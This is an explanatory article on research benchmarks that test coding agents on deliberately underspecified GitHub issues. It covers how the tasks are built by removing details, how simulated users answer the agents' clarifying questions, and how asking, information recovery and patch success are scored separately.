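# Testing coding agents on deliberately underspecified software tasks, stage by stage

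## What is being tested, and why in three stages

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands in a software project over many steps. Researchers mostly test these agents on written requests that contain everything an engineer would need. In a series of experiments that began in 2025, they remove details from the requests and give the agent a simulated user, a second language model that has the complete request and answers questions about it. They score separately whether the agent notices that something is missing, whether its questions recover the missing details, and whether its final code works.

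### From a GitHub issue to a scored task

The requests come from GitHub, a website where open-source projects keep their code. Users and developers report bugs and propose features there in short texts called issues. Whoever solves an issue submits a pull request, a set of changes to the code, usually with new tests that check them. In *SWE-bench* (2023), Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues paired issues from 12 Python projects with the pull requests that resolved them to build a benchmark. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the pull request, and has to write its own set of changes, called a patch.

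Two groups of tests, described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), then check the patch. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the original developers' fix is in, so they check that the problem is gone. PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after that fix, so they check that the patch has not broken anything else. The agent does not see either group. A patch resolves the issue only if it passes all the tests in both groups, and an agent's resolve rate is the percentage of issues it resolves.

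A good issue of this kind can be very short. In one from sympy, a Python library for algebra, the author shows that the function `kernS` crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" and pastes in the error message. The test runs the function on the same input and checks the result.

The scaffold is the program that connects the model to the project and supplies the model's tools, instructions and step limit. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) describes the work as a loop in which the agent takes an action, such as editing a file or running a test, receives the outcome, and continues until a "finish" action turns its edits into a patch. A resolve rate always reflects both the model and the scaffold. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 resolved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of the same issues, with one early scaffold and 28.3% with another.

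### Missing information and double meanings

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues were the first to run the experiment in the form described above, in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025). They later replaced "ambiguity" in the title with "underspecificity", which has a somewhat different meaning. An issue is underspecified when it lacks information that an expert would need to produce a correct solution, and ambiguous when its text allows several readings.

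One of the shortened issues reports that a method fails on byte input in Python 3, unlike its counterpart, which handles both text and binary data. The description has only one meaning, but it doesn't name the method that fails. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked, the simulated user identified it as `Header.fromstring`.

OpenAI discusses an ambiguous issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue's author noticed that a function accepts a `copy` setting but ignores it, and asks whether he has overlooked something. The function may have a bug and should obey the setting, or the behaviour may be intended and the setting a leftover. An engineer can see both readings in the text and choose between them. The issue is also underspecified, because the tests require a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature will be removed) in exact words that appear nowhere in the text. Real issues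 often have both defects, and asking the author a question can resolve either.

### How often real issues leave too much out

OpenAI suspected that some SWE-bench tasks were impossible to solve, so that scores understated what models could do. Working with the benchmark's creators, it recruited 93 Python developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen issues, with three developers assigned to each issue. In its *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, OpenAI told them to imagine an experienced engineer who has the whole codebase but cannot ask for clarification. They graded each issue from 0 to 3 on a scale that does not separate ambiguity from underspecification. A 0 meant that the requirements were clear, and a 1 meant that some details were missing but there was a sensible interpretation. A 2 meant that the text was vague enough to leave it unclear what a successful solution would be, and a 3 meant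 that the issue was almost impossible to understand without further information.

By this measure, 38.3% of the issues were underspecified (graded 2 or 3). King and Flanigan cite the same work as finding that 76% of issues were at least somewhat underspecified and 39% were too vague to determine "what a successful solution would look like". The 39% roughly matches OpenAI's 38.3%, but the 76% does not appear in the text of OpenAI's announcement. It may count all issues graded 1 or worse, but this is unconfirmed, so 38.3% is the safer figure to quote.

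Even that figure depends heavily on the counting rule. OpenAI used the most severe of the three developers' grades, so one dissatisfied developer was enough to flag an issue. The company called this filter probably overzealous. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a reanalysis from Zhejiang University, keeps only the issues on which all three developers agree. After some cleaning, that leaves 61 underspecified issues, under 4% of the 1,699, compared with about 650 under OpenAI's rule. So at least one developer thought the text was good enough to work from in roughly nine in ten of the issues OpenAI flagged.

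*SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) measures the disagreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance. For the clarity of issues, it reports 0.24 in one place and 0.21 in another, while the usual minimum for trustworthy labels is about 0.67. The paper's own team of seven researchers then graded 840 issues from another collection with the same rubric and met every week to settle disputes, but they never reached the minimum either. The share of issues given each score also differs between collections. *MobileDev-Bench* (2026) reviewed 541 issues from mobile apps on a similar scale and gave 15.5% a 2 or 3 and 27.4% a 1.

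Vague issues are common, but nobody can say precisely how common, because competent engineers disagree about which issues are vague. Their labels are therefore a poor basis for testing whether an agent notices a gap. It is easier to start with issues that everyone judged complete and create gaps by removing details.

OpenAI's review happened to produce such a collection. It discarded every issue for which any of the three developers had given the text or the tests a 2 or worse, along with those that had other major flaws, 68.3% of the sample in all. From the rest it took as many of the long tasks as it could and filled up at random to 500. This is SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, objects that the selection favours clearly written issues, unlike the messy ones engineers deal with every day, and that around 90% of the tasks would take an experienced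 engineer less than an hour. For measuring everyday programming that is a real weakness. For an experiment on missing information the clarity is useful, since the main gaps in a shortened issue will be those the experimenter made. (The company has since dropped the benchmark, as OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains, partly over faulty tests.)

### Ambig-SWE and its three conditions

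Sanidhya Vijayvargiya, Xuhui Zhou, Akhila Yerukola, Maarten Sap and Graham Neubig, all of Carnegie Mellon University, first posted their study in February 2025. It covered Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Haiku 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B and Deepseek-v2. They published a later version, *Ambig-SWE*, in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, adding Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder. This version also presents the stages in the order an agent meets them, which is noticing missing information, asking for it, and writing the patch. The first version began with the patch.

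GPT-4o wrote a vague summary of each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, and every agent ran in the OpenHands scaffold under three conditions.

| Condition | What the agent reads | Whom it can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The complete issue | Nobody |
| Hidden | The shortened issue | Nobody |
| Interaction | The shortened issue | A simulated user who holds the complete issue |

The gap in resolve rate between the full and hidden conditions shows how much the missing details hurt the agent's performance. The gap between the hidden and interaction conditions shows how much the agent recovers by asking questions. The comparison is slightly inexact because the simulated user also knows which files need changing, so an agent in the interaction condition can learn this, while the full condition doesn't provide it.

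The models almost never asked questions unless told to, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues ordered them to ask in the interaction condition. The resolve rate in that condition therefore measures how well an agent does when it is required to ask. To test whether agents would choose to ask, they ran a separate experiment in which the agent received either the complete or the shortened issue and was allowed, but not required, to ask questions.

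Later work makes the tasks underspecified in other ways. *Asking What Matters* (2026) removes chosen categories of information from the Verified issues, whereas Ambig-SWE shortens the whole text. King and Flanigan replace the issue with a user's opening message, so everything else has to come out in conversation.

### Three ways to fail the same issue

The test has three stages because a failed patch does not show what went wrong. One of the Verified issues shows how many different problems can lead to the same fail.

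The issue concerns `InheritDocstrings`, a tool inside astropy, a Python library for astronomy. Programmers attach short explanations, or docstrings, to the functions they write. When a new class of objects builds on an older one, `InheritDocstrings` copies the old explanations to wherever the new class has none. It skips properties, which are functions that other code reads as if they were stored values, because it relies on a check called `inspect.isfunction`, which returns `False` for a property. The shortened issue leaves out the file, the name of the check and the behaviour the author expects. It keeps only the statement that the tool fails to handle properties because it relies on function checks that miss them.

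An agent that asks no questions may still solve the task. It can search the project for the name, read the code and find the check, in which case the missing details only slow it down. But it may instead take "fails to handle" to mean that properties cause a crash, guard against a crash that never occurs, and submit a patch that fails the new test.

When ordered to ask questions, Llama 3.1 70B asked whether any workarounds existed and whether the problem was specific to properties or general. The simulated user had no information on workarounds and answered the other question by more or less repeating the complaint. The model had used up its questions and had no more useful information than before. Other models did better on the same issue. Claude Haiku 3.5 asked where the tool was and received the file's path, and Deepseek's model asked how the tool worked and received the name of the faulty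 check.

An agent can still write a bad patch after getting good answers. Suppose it learns the file and the check, then replaces the check with one that accepts properties but rejects ordinary functions. Properties now inherit their explanations, but functions no longer do. The FAIL_TO_PASS test for properties passes, a PASS_TO_PASS test for functions fails, and the issue counts as unresolved.

All three agents score zero, but each needs a different fix. The agent that never asked needs instructions or training that make it ask when something is missing. Llama asked the wrong question, and encouraging it to ask more often would only produce more questions about workarounds. The agent with the badly chosen check already had what it needed from the user, so it has to get better at programming or at working new facts into a plan. A resolve rate also doesn't reveal the opposite fault, which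 is questioning the user about issues that are already complete. An agent that does this may resolve just as many issues, but its users will find it tiresome.

A model can also show one of these failures without the others. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question in the experiment where asking was optional, however strongly the instructions encouraged it. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues forced it to ask before doing anything else, it got more information from the simulated user than any other model they tested. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered almost exactly the same amount of information with their questions, but Sonnet resolved 39.6% of the issues in the interaction condition and Haiku resolved 26.8%. Haiku seems to be weaker at programming in general rather than especially bad at using answers, because each model's score after asking was about 80% of its own score in the full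 condition.

King and Flanigan's results show how misleading a resolve rate can be on its own. In their version of the task, GPT-5 resolved 47.5% of the issues and the smaller GPT-5-mini resolved 34.3% with the ordinary OpenHands scaffold. With a scaffold modelled on Ambig-SWE's, which has the agent question the user, they resolved 54.6% and 54.2%. The tools were the same in both runs. Under the ordinary scaffold, GPT-5-mini averaged about two turns of conversation per issue, compared with GPT-5's twelve, so much of the gap probably came from how little GPT-5-mini talked to the user rather than from weaker programming ability.

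## Removing details from a software issue

A shortened issue has to withhold something the agent needs and still give it a rough idea of the problem. The experimenter also has to know what was removed, because a good question from the agent should recover it. Researchers have summarised the whole issue, removed selected kinds of information from it, or replaced it with a single opening request. All of them started from SWE-bench Verified and used a language model for most of the rewriting.

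### Summarising the whole issue

*Ambig-SWE* instructed GPT-4o to leave the important details out of its summaries, so that a coding agent would understand the general problem but could not solve it. According to the main text, the researchers also asked GPT-4o to preserve specific terminology, but the prompt in the appendix contains no such instruction, and most of the terminology disappeared.

The researchers measured how much of each issue survived. Their first measure, ROUGE-1 recall, is a simple fraction:

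ROUGE-1 recall = (words of the complete issue that also occur in the summary) / (all words of the complete issue)

Word recall averaged 0.179, so about 18 of every 100 words in the original issue survived in the summary. ROUGE-L recall, which counts only words that occur in the same order in both texts, averaged 0.111. Entity recall measures the fraction of names of particular things that survived, which in a software issue would mostly be functions, classes and files. It averaged 0.085, but the median was only 0.030. Half of the summaries kept 3% of the names or fewer, and a minority that kept many names pulled the average up.

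These figures show that the cuts were drastic, but not that they removed the right details. Length alone limits recall. A 40-word summary of a 400-word issue cannot score above 0.1, even if all its words come from the original. An issue with a long pasted error log can lose most of its words and still keep the one sentence an engineer would need, but removing only a method name can make a short issue much harder.

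The paper's remaining measure, BERTScore, compares texts by meaning. The summaries scored −0.111 against their original issues, and on the usual rescaled version, zero is roughly the score for two unrelated sentences. The published examples clearly describe their issues, so the negative score probably comes from comparing a sentence or two of prose with a page of code and logs.

In a separate step, a language model produced a more useful record by comparing the issue with its summary and listing every fact the summary lacks. The researchers told it to ignore differences of wording and style, so it should list a missing `FileNotFoundError` message but not a less detailed explanation of the same bug. The list shows what the agent could usefully ask about, but gives decisive and trivial facts equal space.

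In the full condition, but not the hidden one, the agent also received "hints", which are the developers' own conversation about the issue. The researchers included them to widen the gap in knowledge. The difference in resolve rate between the two conditions therefore includes the effect of losing the hints, and it probably overstates the effect of shortening the issue. The simulated user had the hints too, so an agent could recover some of them by asking. King and Flanigan keep such comments out of their simulated user's knowledge because the comments can contain the solution.

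### Removing chosen kinds of information

A summary takes away a little of everything, so when the agent then fails, it is hard to say which missing detail was to blame. *Asking What Matters*, which Vijayvargiya and Neubig wrote with a third researcher, Viswanathan, and which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, takes a more controlled approach. It sorts the contents of an issue into six categories:

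- **Error information:** what is going wrong and how anyone can tell, such as an error message or a description of the incorrect output.
- **Reproduction steps:** the commands, inputs or conditions that trigger the failure.
- **Implementation details:** proposals for how to write the fix.
- **Version and environment:** software versions, operating system and settings.
- **External references:** links, documentation and earlier changes, along with any description of what they contain.
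- **Expected behaviour:** what should happen instead.

The researchers read human annotators' notes on underspecified SWE-bench issues to see which of these details real issues lack. One annotator, for example, complained about an issue in Django, a Python web framework. The issue's author reported that deleting a record fails to preserve certain relationships but didn't say which ones or give an example. The researchers recorded the issue as missing error information, reproduction steps and expected behaviour.

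The paper is inconsistent about how often each category is missing. Its table of categories lists error information as missing from 65% of the underspecified issues, but its text gives that figure for expected behaviour. The abstract published by ICML contains no frequencies, so it can't show which is correct. Among five annotated examples in the appendix, expected behaviour is missing from four and error information from three. This fits the text slightly better, but five examples are far too few to resolve the discrepancy.

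The mix-up affects the paper's argument. The researchers hold that the category most often missing is not the one that matters most for success, so an agent should not simply ask about whatever is most often absent. They found that error information is the most valuable category, but if the table is right, it is also the one most often missing, which largely removes the mismatch between frequency and value.

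To build the tasks, GPT-5 read each of the 500 complete issues together with its fix and tests, and recorded which categories were present, with examples. The researchers then chose one to three categories at random, and GPT-5 rewrote the issue without them. The rewritten text had to sound like a real developer's incomplete report and could not mention that anything was missing. For later versions of the same issue, GPT-5 was also given the categories hidden in earlier ones, so that it would write something different. This produced 1,500 variants, three per issue, of which the researchers checked 50 by hand.

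GPT-5 had to remove links and descriptions of outside sources completely, but it could keep a vague description of error information and expected behaviour where removing everything would make the text unnatural. This exception is sensible, since a bug report needs to mention a bug. However, it means that some trace of the error usually remains when error information is hidden, so differences between categories partly reflect how thoroughly each one was removed.

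### One issue before and after

The paper works through one example, an issue from the astronomy library astropy. When a user adds a structured array, whose rows contain several named fields, to a `Table`, astropy wraps the array in a class named `NdarrayMixin`. The issue's author explains that the wrapping made up for weaknesses in the ordinary `Column` class, particularly when saving data, and that an earlier change has probably made it unnecessary. The author proposes to add a warning now and, in version 5.2, to delete the clause that does the wrapping.

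In this issue, GPT-5 found every category except error information. The random draw selected version and environment, external references, and expected behaviour for removal. The table compares the main details before and after.

| Complete issue | Shortened issue |
|---|---|
| The classes `Table` and `NdarrayMixin`, by name | "The tabular container" and "a mixin" |
| Change number 12644, which made the wrapping unnecessary | "Improved support for structured arrays" |
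| Versions 5.1 and 5.2 | Nothing |
| A warning that tells users to wrap their data in `Column` | A question about how much notice users should get |
| From 5.2, astropy stores structured arrays as `Column` | A remark that users may expect a plain column |
| Delete the clause that does the wrapping | A title that suggests removing the wrapping |

GPT-5 changed more of the issue than the method implies. It removed the class names, which belong to none of the three selected categories. It had labelled the warning as both expected behaviour and an implementation detail, so hiding the expected behaviour also removed part of the implementation details, which were supposed to stay. Some of the details it had listed as present were never in the issue, because they describe the developers' fix. The shortened version also adds material, including a claim that the wrapping affects type checks and a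 list of open questions for the developers. If an agent fails on this variant, we therefore can't confidently attribute the failure to the missing version numbers.

This variant has a more basic problem. The developers' fix deletes the clause, and the shortened title still suggests removing the wrapping. An agent that searches the project for where astropy wraps arrays could well write the right patch without asking any questions.

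### Starting from the title

King and Flanigan go further and leave almost no written specification. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, only the title of each issue and had it rephrase the title as the opening line of a conversation with a programmer. The prompt also briefly described the user the model should imitate.

A title can still reveal most of the solution, as in the astropy issue, whose title names `NdarrayMixin` and proposes removing the conversion. So King and Flanigan added a revision step, in which the same model sees the whole issue and checks whether the draft misrepresents what the user wants or contains too much detail. A detail counts as too much if it can be removed without changing the user's broad intent, such as fixing a bug or upgrading a dependency.

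They then read all 500 requests themselves and changed 13% of them, or about 65. The changes were minor adjustments to framing, since some drafts asked an open-ended question where the user should have asked for a fix. The review therefore ensures that the agent has a definite task, but it is weaker evidence that nothing exploitable is left. The opening request stays fixed once approved, so agents working on the same issue always start from the same words.

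This design is better suited to studying whole conversations than to testing whether an agent notices missing details. Every task is incomplete, so an agent that always asks for clarification is always right to ask. Testing whether an agent notices missing details also requires complete issues, as in *Ambig-SWE*.

### Artificial gaps and natural ones

The main objection to this approach is that real people don't leave out details the way a language model does when told to. *Ambig-SWE* tested this by comparing its summaries with SWE-bench issues that annotators had marked as underspecified. A language model proposed descriptions of how the two sets of text differed, then checked which descriptions were accurate.

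The natural issues contained more code, error messages and references to particular files and lines than the generated summaries. They also had more information on how to reproduce the problem, more links, and more unfinished sentences and thinking aloud. The comparison found nothing that was more common in the summaries.

The paper's examples show how widely real issues vary in detail. One Django issue names a command, its verbosity setting and the two functions involved, and describes a case where the output goes to the wrong place. A sympy issue contains little more than a request to implement text printing for singularity functions. The researchers use the sympy issue to argue that some real reports are as vague as their summaries. They add that links and a conversational style may make no difference to the agent, because it cannot open outside pages.

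The argument about links is not entirely convincing. *Asking What Matters* includes an annotated astropy issue about converting a list of tables into an array. The issue's details are behind a Stack Overflow link, and the annotator expected engineers to have trouble working out how the problem arises or what should happen instead. Some natural issues are incomplete because the people who wrote them linked to the explanation. A careful reader can also tell from the link that something is missing, and the summary removes that clue along with the explanation.

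The objection casts more doubt on an agent's success at noticing missing details than on its failure. A vague sentence or two is easy to tell apart from a full bug report, so an agent might pass the test by reacting to the length alone. An agent that still fails will probably do no better on natural issues, where missing details are harder to spot among working code and real error messages. For the patches, heavy cutting probably increases both the harm from missing details and the benefit of asking, so the same experiment on natural issues might well produce smaller effects.

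The researchers had a good reason for not running it. A naturally underspecified issue has no verified complete version, so the simulated user would have nothing reliable to add to what the agent had read. If the resolve rate rose after a conversation, the researchers could not tell whether the agent had filled a real gap or benefited from something else. Removing details from a complete issue is less realistic, but the experimenter knows what information is missing.

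### Finding requirements in the finished code

In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) criticise King and Flanigan's tasks as synthetic because the details were left out on purpose. In their own benchmark, they keep each issue exactly as its author wrote it and reconstruct the missing information from the change that the developers eventually accepted.

They began by asking ten experienced engineers from large technology companies what developers need to know before they start, what they usually have to find out, and which omissions most often lead to a wrong implementation. The interviews produced 57 sample questions with answers and another set of six categories: functional intent, business semantics, technical context, interfaces and protocols, code structure and naming, and the meaning of data structures. These categories mostly describe decisions about the solution. Error messages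 and reproduction steps, which take up two of the six categories in *Asking What Matters*, have no separate category here.

Agents built on GPT-5.4 then read each issue together with the project and the accepted change, and looked for information that the implementation needed but the issue did not fully specify. They wrote each finding as a question and an answer. Another agent checked that each answer was supported by the evidence, agreed with the final code, and didn't give away how to write the fix. Two of the paper's authors then independently reviewed every item.

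One of the issues comes from OpenRefine, a tool for cleaning up data. Its import function strips spaces from the ends of values in tab-separated files even when the user has switched that off. The reconstructed question is whether the fix should change how the tool treats spaces in all similar formats. The answer is that it should affect only tab-separated files, not comma-separated ones. The accepted change does this by adding two settings to the code that reads tab-separated files.

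Zhou and colleagues started the procedure with more than 2,000 pairs of issues and accepted changes and ended with 163 tasks. Most of the rest were unsuitable, would not run or had unreliable tests. The remaining issues omit an average of 4.5 requirements each. Functional intent is the most common category of missing requirement, with 1.2 per issue, followed by interfaces and protocols, with about one.

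These gaps are natural, but the list depends on hindsight. The accepted change shows what the developers did, but it can be hard to tell whether they had to do it or chose to. The OpenRefine example is also doubtful because the issue mentions only tab-separated files, so a careful engineer would probably leave the other format alone without asking. Zhou and colleagues want to know whether agents work out such requirements for themselves, and their agents have no user to ask.

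Their material could still help with the problem that stopped the *Ambig-SWE* researchers. Adding the reconstructed answers to a naturally incomplete issue would produce a more complete version, which a simulated user could answer from. Zhou and colleagues instead use the answers to work out at what point a failed attempt went wrong.

### Checking that the removal mattered

Whatever the method, the experimenter needs evidence that the agent performs worse without the removed details. The obvious check is to compare resolve rates in the full and hidden conditions. In *Asking What Matters*, the rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7% over 700 of the variants. This drop is much too large to attribute to chance, so removing the selected categories lowered performance overall.

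The agent still solved 54% as many issues from the shortened text as from the complete text. If it would also have solved those issues from the complete text, then it didn't need the missing details for them, perhaps because it could find them in the code or make a good guess.

The model may also have remembered the missing details from its training. The issues and their fixes have been public for years, and *Ambig-SWE* names leaked training data as one possible reason why some models do well on shortened issues. In one issue, about how a program should interpret two-digit years, Qwen 3 Coder supplied the missing detail from what it knew of internet and Unix date standards. It assumed that the existing cutoff was wrong and wrote a correct fix without exploring much of the code.

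King and Flanigan instead check their tasks by keeping the opening request and removing the user, so that every later message from the agent gets the reply that the user is not available. On a sample of 50 issues, GPT-5-mini's resolve rate fell from 68% to 40% and GPT-5's from 58% to 44%. Qwen 3 Coder, in a smaller version than the one in *Ambig-SWE*, fell from 38% to 26%, and Devstral 2 Small from 42% to 32%. In a sample this small, Devstral's ten-point drop is a net loss of only five issues, and repeated runs of the same agent might differ by nearly that much. The drop also depends on how well each agent asks questions. A small drop could mean that the missing details were unimportant, or that the agent failed to get them even when the user was available.

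Both checks give averages, which cannot show whether removing details mattered for a particular issue. That would require running the same agent several times on both versions to find the issues it usually solves with the details and usually fails without them. This matters when scoring whether agents notice missing details. Every shortened issue is labeled "underspecified" because details were removed, even if the agent can solve it without them. An agent that finds what it needs in the code and submits a correct patch without asking a question is still scored as having failed to notice the missing details.

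## The simulated user who holds the missing details

Researchers use a language model to play the user because using people would be impractical. The people who reported the SWE-bench issues did so years ago, and testing six models on 500 issues takes 3,000 conversations. Hired engineers would have to study every issue before they could answer questions about it, and by the sixth agent they would remember what the first five had asked. Vijayvargiya and colleagues want a source that supplies missing information when the agent asks for it, so that they can see what the agent does with it, and they say they are not trying to imitate real users.

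The simulated user has to give the agent the details it asks for and no others, so that good questions get more information than bad ones. When the complete issue doesn't contain an answer, the simulated user should say so instead of guessing, and it should leave finding the fix to the agent.

### Ambig-SWE's user

In *Ambig-SWE*, GPT-4o plays a GitHub user reporting an issue. Its prompt contains the complete issue, the developers' discussion, the paths of the files that need changing and a note that the coder has only a summary. Its instructions are to answer questions that relate directly to this information, stay in character, keep replies short and stop after three turns. If a question is unrelated or GPT-4o is unsure, it should reply "I don't have that information".

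The paper's main text describes a stricter user than this, one who answers only from what the issue explicitly states and so knows no more than the original reporter did. But most of the discussion came after the report, and the file paths come from the developers' fix. The appendix explains that the file paths were added because a real user may know more than they first wrote down, and because a path is useful on every issue, which makes it easy to track which agents ask for one and how they use it.

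The prompt asks the simulated user to be brief but doesn't forbid it from volunteering facts, and nothing checks a reply before the agent reads it. The three-turn limit also doesn't cap the number of questions, because an agent can put several into one message. Qwen 3 Coder averaged six questions per issue.

### What four agents learned about InheritDocstrings

On the `InheritDocstrings` issue, in which astropy's tool for copying docstrings skips properties, the simulation worked as intended for Deepseek's model. The agent asked about the mechanism, and the user named the faulty check. When the agent also asked whether any existing tests showed the problem, the user said it didn't have that information.

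The simulated user told Llama 3.1 70B little beyond the original complaint. It could have named the faulty check, as it did for Deepseek's model, but Llama had not asked about the cause. Withholding this detail is correct for the experiment because it makes the reply depend on the question. But a real user who had already traced the bug to one function would very probably have mentioned it, so Llama might have done better with one.

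Qwen 3 Coder asked about the symptom, namely which classes or modules showed the issue, rather than where the tool was. The simulated user still answered with the file that needed the fix, `astropy/utils/misc.py`, which is the same path Claude Haiku 3.5 got. The path probably came from the list of files in the prompt. It saved Qwen very little work, since an agent can find the tool by searching the project for its name.

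### Checking replies before the agent reads them

King and Flanigan simulate the user with a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B, the open model that also drafted their opening requests, so that other researchers can keep running the same user. They give the model only the text of the issue, without the developers' comments. They also assign each issue a persona, with a name and one of five descriptions, to add some variety to the conversations.

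Their prompt is far more detailed than the one for GPT-4o. It forbids the simulated user to volunteer information, invent code or error messages, or claim to have run anything. If the agent asks for a traceback (the record of function calls that led to an error), the user must paste all of it. If the agent sends a long list of questions, the user may answer only some of them.

The model drafts a reply, then checks it against a list of eleven possible violations, including oversharing, incomplete answers and made-up information. A separate check catches replies that are too long. If either check finds a fault, the model rewrites the reply.

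To test whether the revision step helps, King and Flanigan had human annotators judge 120 conversations with it and 120 without it. The annotators checked whether the user was faithful to the issue, kept to its goal and respected the limits of its situation, such as being unable to run code. With revision, 117 conversations had no faults, compared with 99 without. Revision mainly corrected replies that strayed from the goal or claimed abilities the user didn't have. Faithfulness was already high, at 97.8% of replies without revision and 99.7% with it. None of the three criteria covers whether the user gave away more than the question called for, so the result provides little evidence about oversharing.

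A model that checks its own draft may repeat its mistake. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate supervisor to check the simulated client's replies. Its 100 tasks come from paid jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and the agent has to question the client before it builds the software. The supervisor compares every draft reply with the complete requirements. It rejects contradictions, invented rules, answers that leave out something the agent specifically asked for, and substantial new information that the agent didn't ask for. The client then revises the rejected reply, and the agent sees only the approved version. If an agent simply asks for the whole specification, the client has to ask which part it wants to discuss.

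The supervisor reviewed replies to 4,418 questions and sent back 561, about one in eight. Li and colleagues compared the first and final versions of those 561 with the requirements:

| First draft | Final reply | Share of the 561 |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Correct | 46.0% |
| Correct | Correct | 43.7% |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 7.5% |
| Correct | Incorrect | 2.9% |

About 300 of the rejected drafts contained an error, and about 58 of the final replies still did. Nearly half of the rejected drafts were correct, but the supervisor may still have been right to reject them, because a correct reply can be incomplete or disclose too much.

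The comparison leaves out the 3,857 replies that the supervisor approved at once. Client and supervisor both run on GPT-5.6 Luna, so they may misread a requirement in the same way, and the supervisor would then approve the error. The figures show that review removes many errors, but not how many still reach the agent. They also suggest how often a simulated user might err without review, since a recent model got at least 300 of 4,418 first drafts wrong, or about 7%, even with the full requirements in front of it. GPT-4o has an easier task in *Ambig-SWE*, because an issue is much shorter than a software specification, but it is also an older model.

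### How the user distorts each score

The simulated user has little effect on the score for noticing missing information, because that score depends on whether the agent asks at all, which is settled before the user replies. The other two scores depend heavily on the replies.

A simulated user that volunteers too much makes an agent's questions look better than they are. An agent could ask whether there is anything else it should know and receive the error message, the expected behaviour and the cause. This inflates the measured information gain and, in turn, the resolve rate in the interaction condition. It also narrows the gap between agents that ask well and agents that ask badly. An experimenter can test for this by sending the simulated user questions that request nothing specific and counting the facts it reveals.

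Privileged knowledge mainly inflates the resolve rate. If the developers' discussion contains the fix, an agent can get it by asking the user instead of working it out. File paths can also raise the information gain, which counts a path as new information even when the agent could have found it in the code. Most models in *Ambig-SWE* resolved issues more often when they obtained file paths, but the agents chose when to ask, so those issues may differ in other ways. A cleaner test would rerun the same agents with a user that has only the issue.

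If the simulated user invents a requirement, the agent will probably write a worse patch. Its information gain may still rise, because *Ambig-SWE*'s main measure records how much the agent's knowledge has changed, not whether the new information is true. The user may also claim not to know something the issue contains, which lowers the scores for both the patch and information gain and makes a good question look unanswerable. *Ambig-SWE*'s prompt may encourage this second error by telling the user to decline whenever it is unsure. Comparing each reply with the complete issue would expose both errors.

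The simulated user is also more patient than most people. It answers at once, however many questions the agent asks and however obvious they are. This favours agents that ask a lot and hides the drawbacks of false alarms, since needless questions do the agent no harm. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one and offer the turn limit as a partial remedy.

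A less patient user can change the outcome. In one of King and Flanigan's conversations, GPT-5 sent a long list of questions about a simple fix, and the user answered two. GPT-5 never returned to its question about improper inputs, and its patch ignored such inputs when it should have raised an error. GPT-5-mini asked two useful questions about the same issue. Running agents with both a patient and an impatient user would show how much an agent's score depends on the user's patience.

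The simulated user is less helpful than a person in one respect, because it speaks only when the agent contacts it, whereas people watch and interrupt. King and Flanigan cite a study of real coding sessions in which users corrected or rejected the agent's output 44% of the time. An agent that never asks questions may do better in real use than in these experiments, because someone will stop it when it goes wrong.

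### Comparisons with real users

Recorded coding sessions show what a real person said, so a simulated user can be compared with that person directly. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned 109 such sessions into tasks for new agents. Its simulated user works from an analysis of the original person's messages and stays silent unless the agent's progress calls for one of them. Four annotators saw pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with the simulated user, and had to pick the real one. In 312 judgments, they picked the simulated user 46% of the time (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%), so they may have been doing no better than guessing.

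It is easier for a simulated user to pass for a person than to do what a particular person would do. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested several simulated users on 89 recorded sessions, most of them from *SWE-Together*. At each point where the real user had replied, each simulated user wrote its own reply, and a language model rated how similar the two were in content and style, from 0 to 100. A model given a list of the user's goals and a plain prompt scored 26.3. The simulated user from *SWE-Together* scored 51.3, even though its prompt contains the real messages. Kim and colleagues' own design, which also records the conditions under which the person raised each request, scored 53.2.

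They then replayed each session with two agents, one told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and the other told to avoid them. The second agent should win more often, since it gives the user less to correct. Counting ties as half a win, it won 66.3% of the comparisons with Kim and colleagues' own simulated user. With the other designs it won between 50.6% and 55.6%, which is not reliably better than chance. A simulated user can therefore sound convincing and still fail to favor an agent that avoids what the real user disliked.

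The faults depended on the design. The plainly prompted user asked for something earlier than the real person had in 77.5% of its replays. The *SWE-Together* user did so in 12.9%, but in 96.1% it let the agent carry on at some point where the real person had stepped in. A language model assigned these labels, and Kim and colleagues are comparing rivals with their own system. The plain prompt is the closest of these designs to *Ambig-SWE*'s, although GPT-4o has less opportunity to speak too early there because it only answers questions.

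Kim and colleagues also asked 16 people to judge simulated versions of themselves. The participants said that 49% of the replies sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not. Five found their simulated selves wordier or more formal than they were.

None of this shows how resolve rates would change if people answered the questions. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) comes closer. It tests a method for helping people check generated code, and the pass rate with real users was between the rates in simulated runs with DeepSeek and with GPT. That is mildly reassuring, but the real users worked on only eight tasks.

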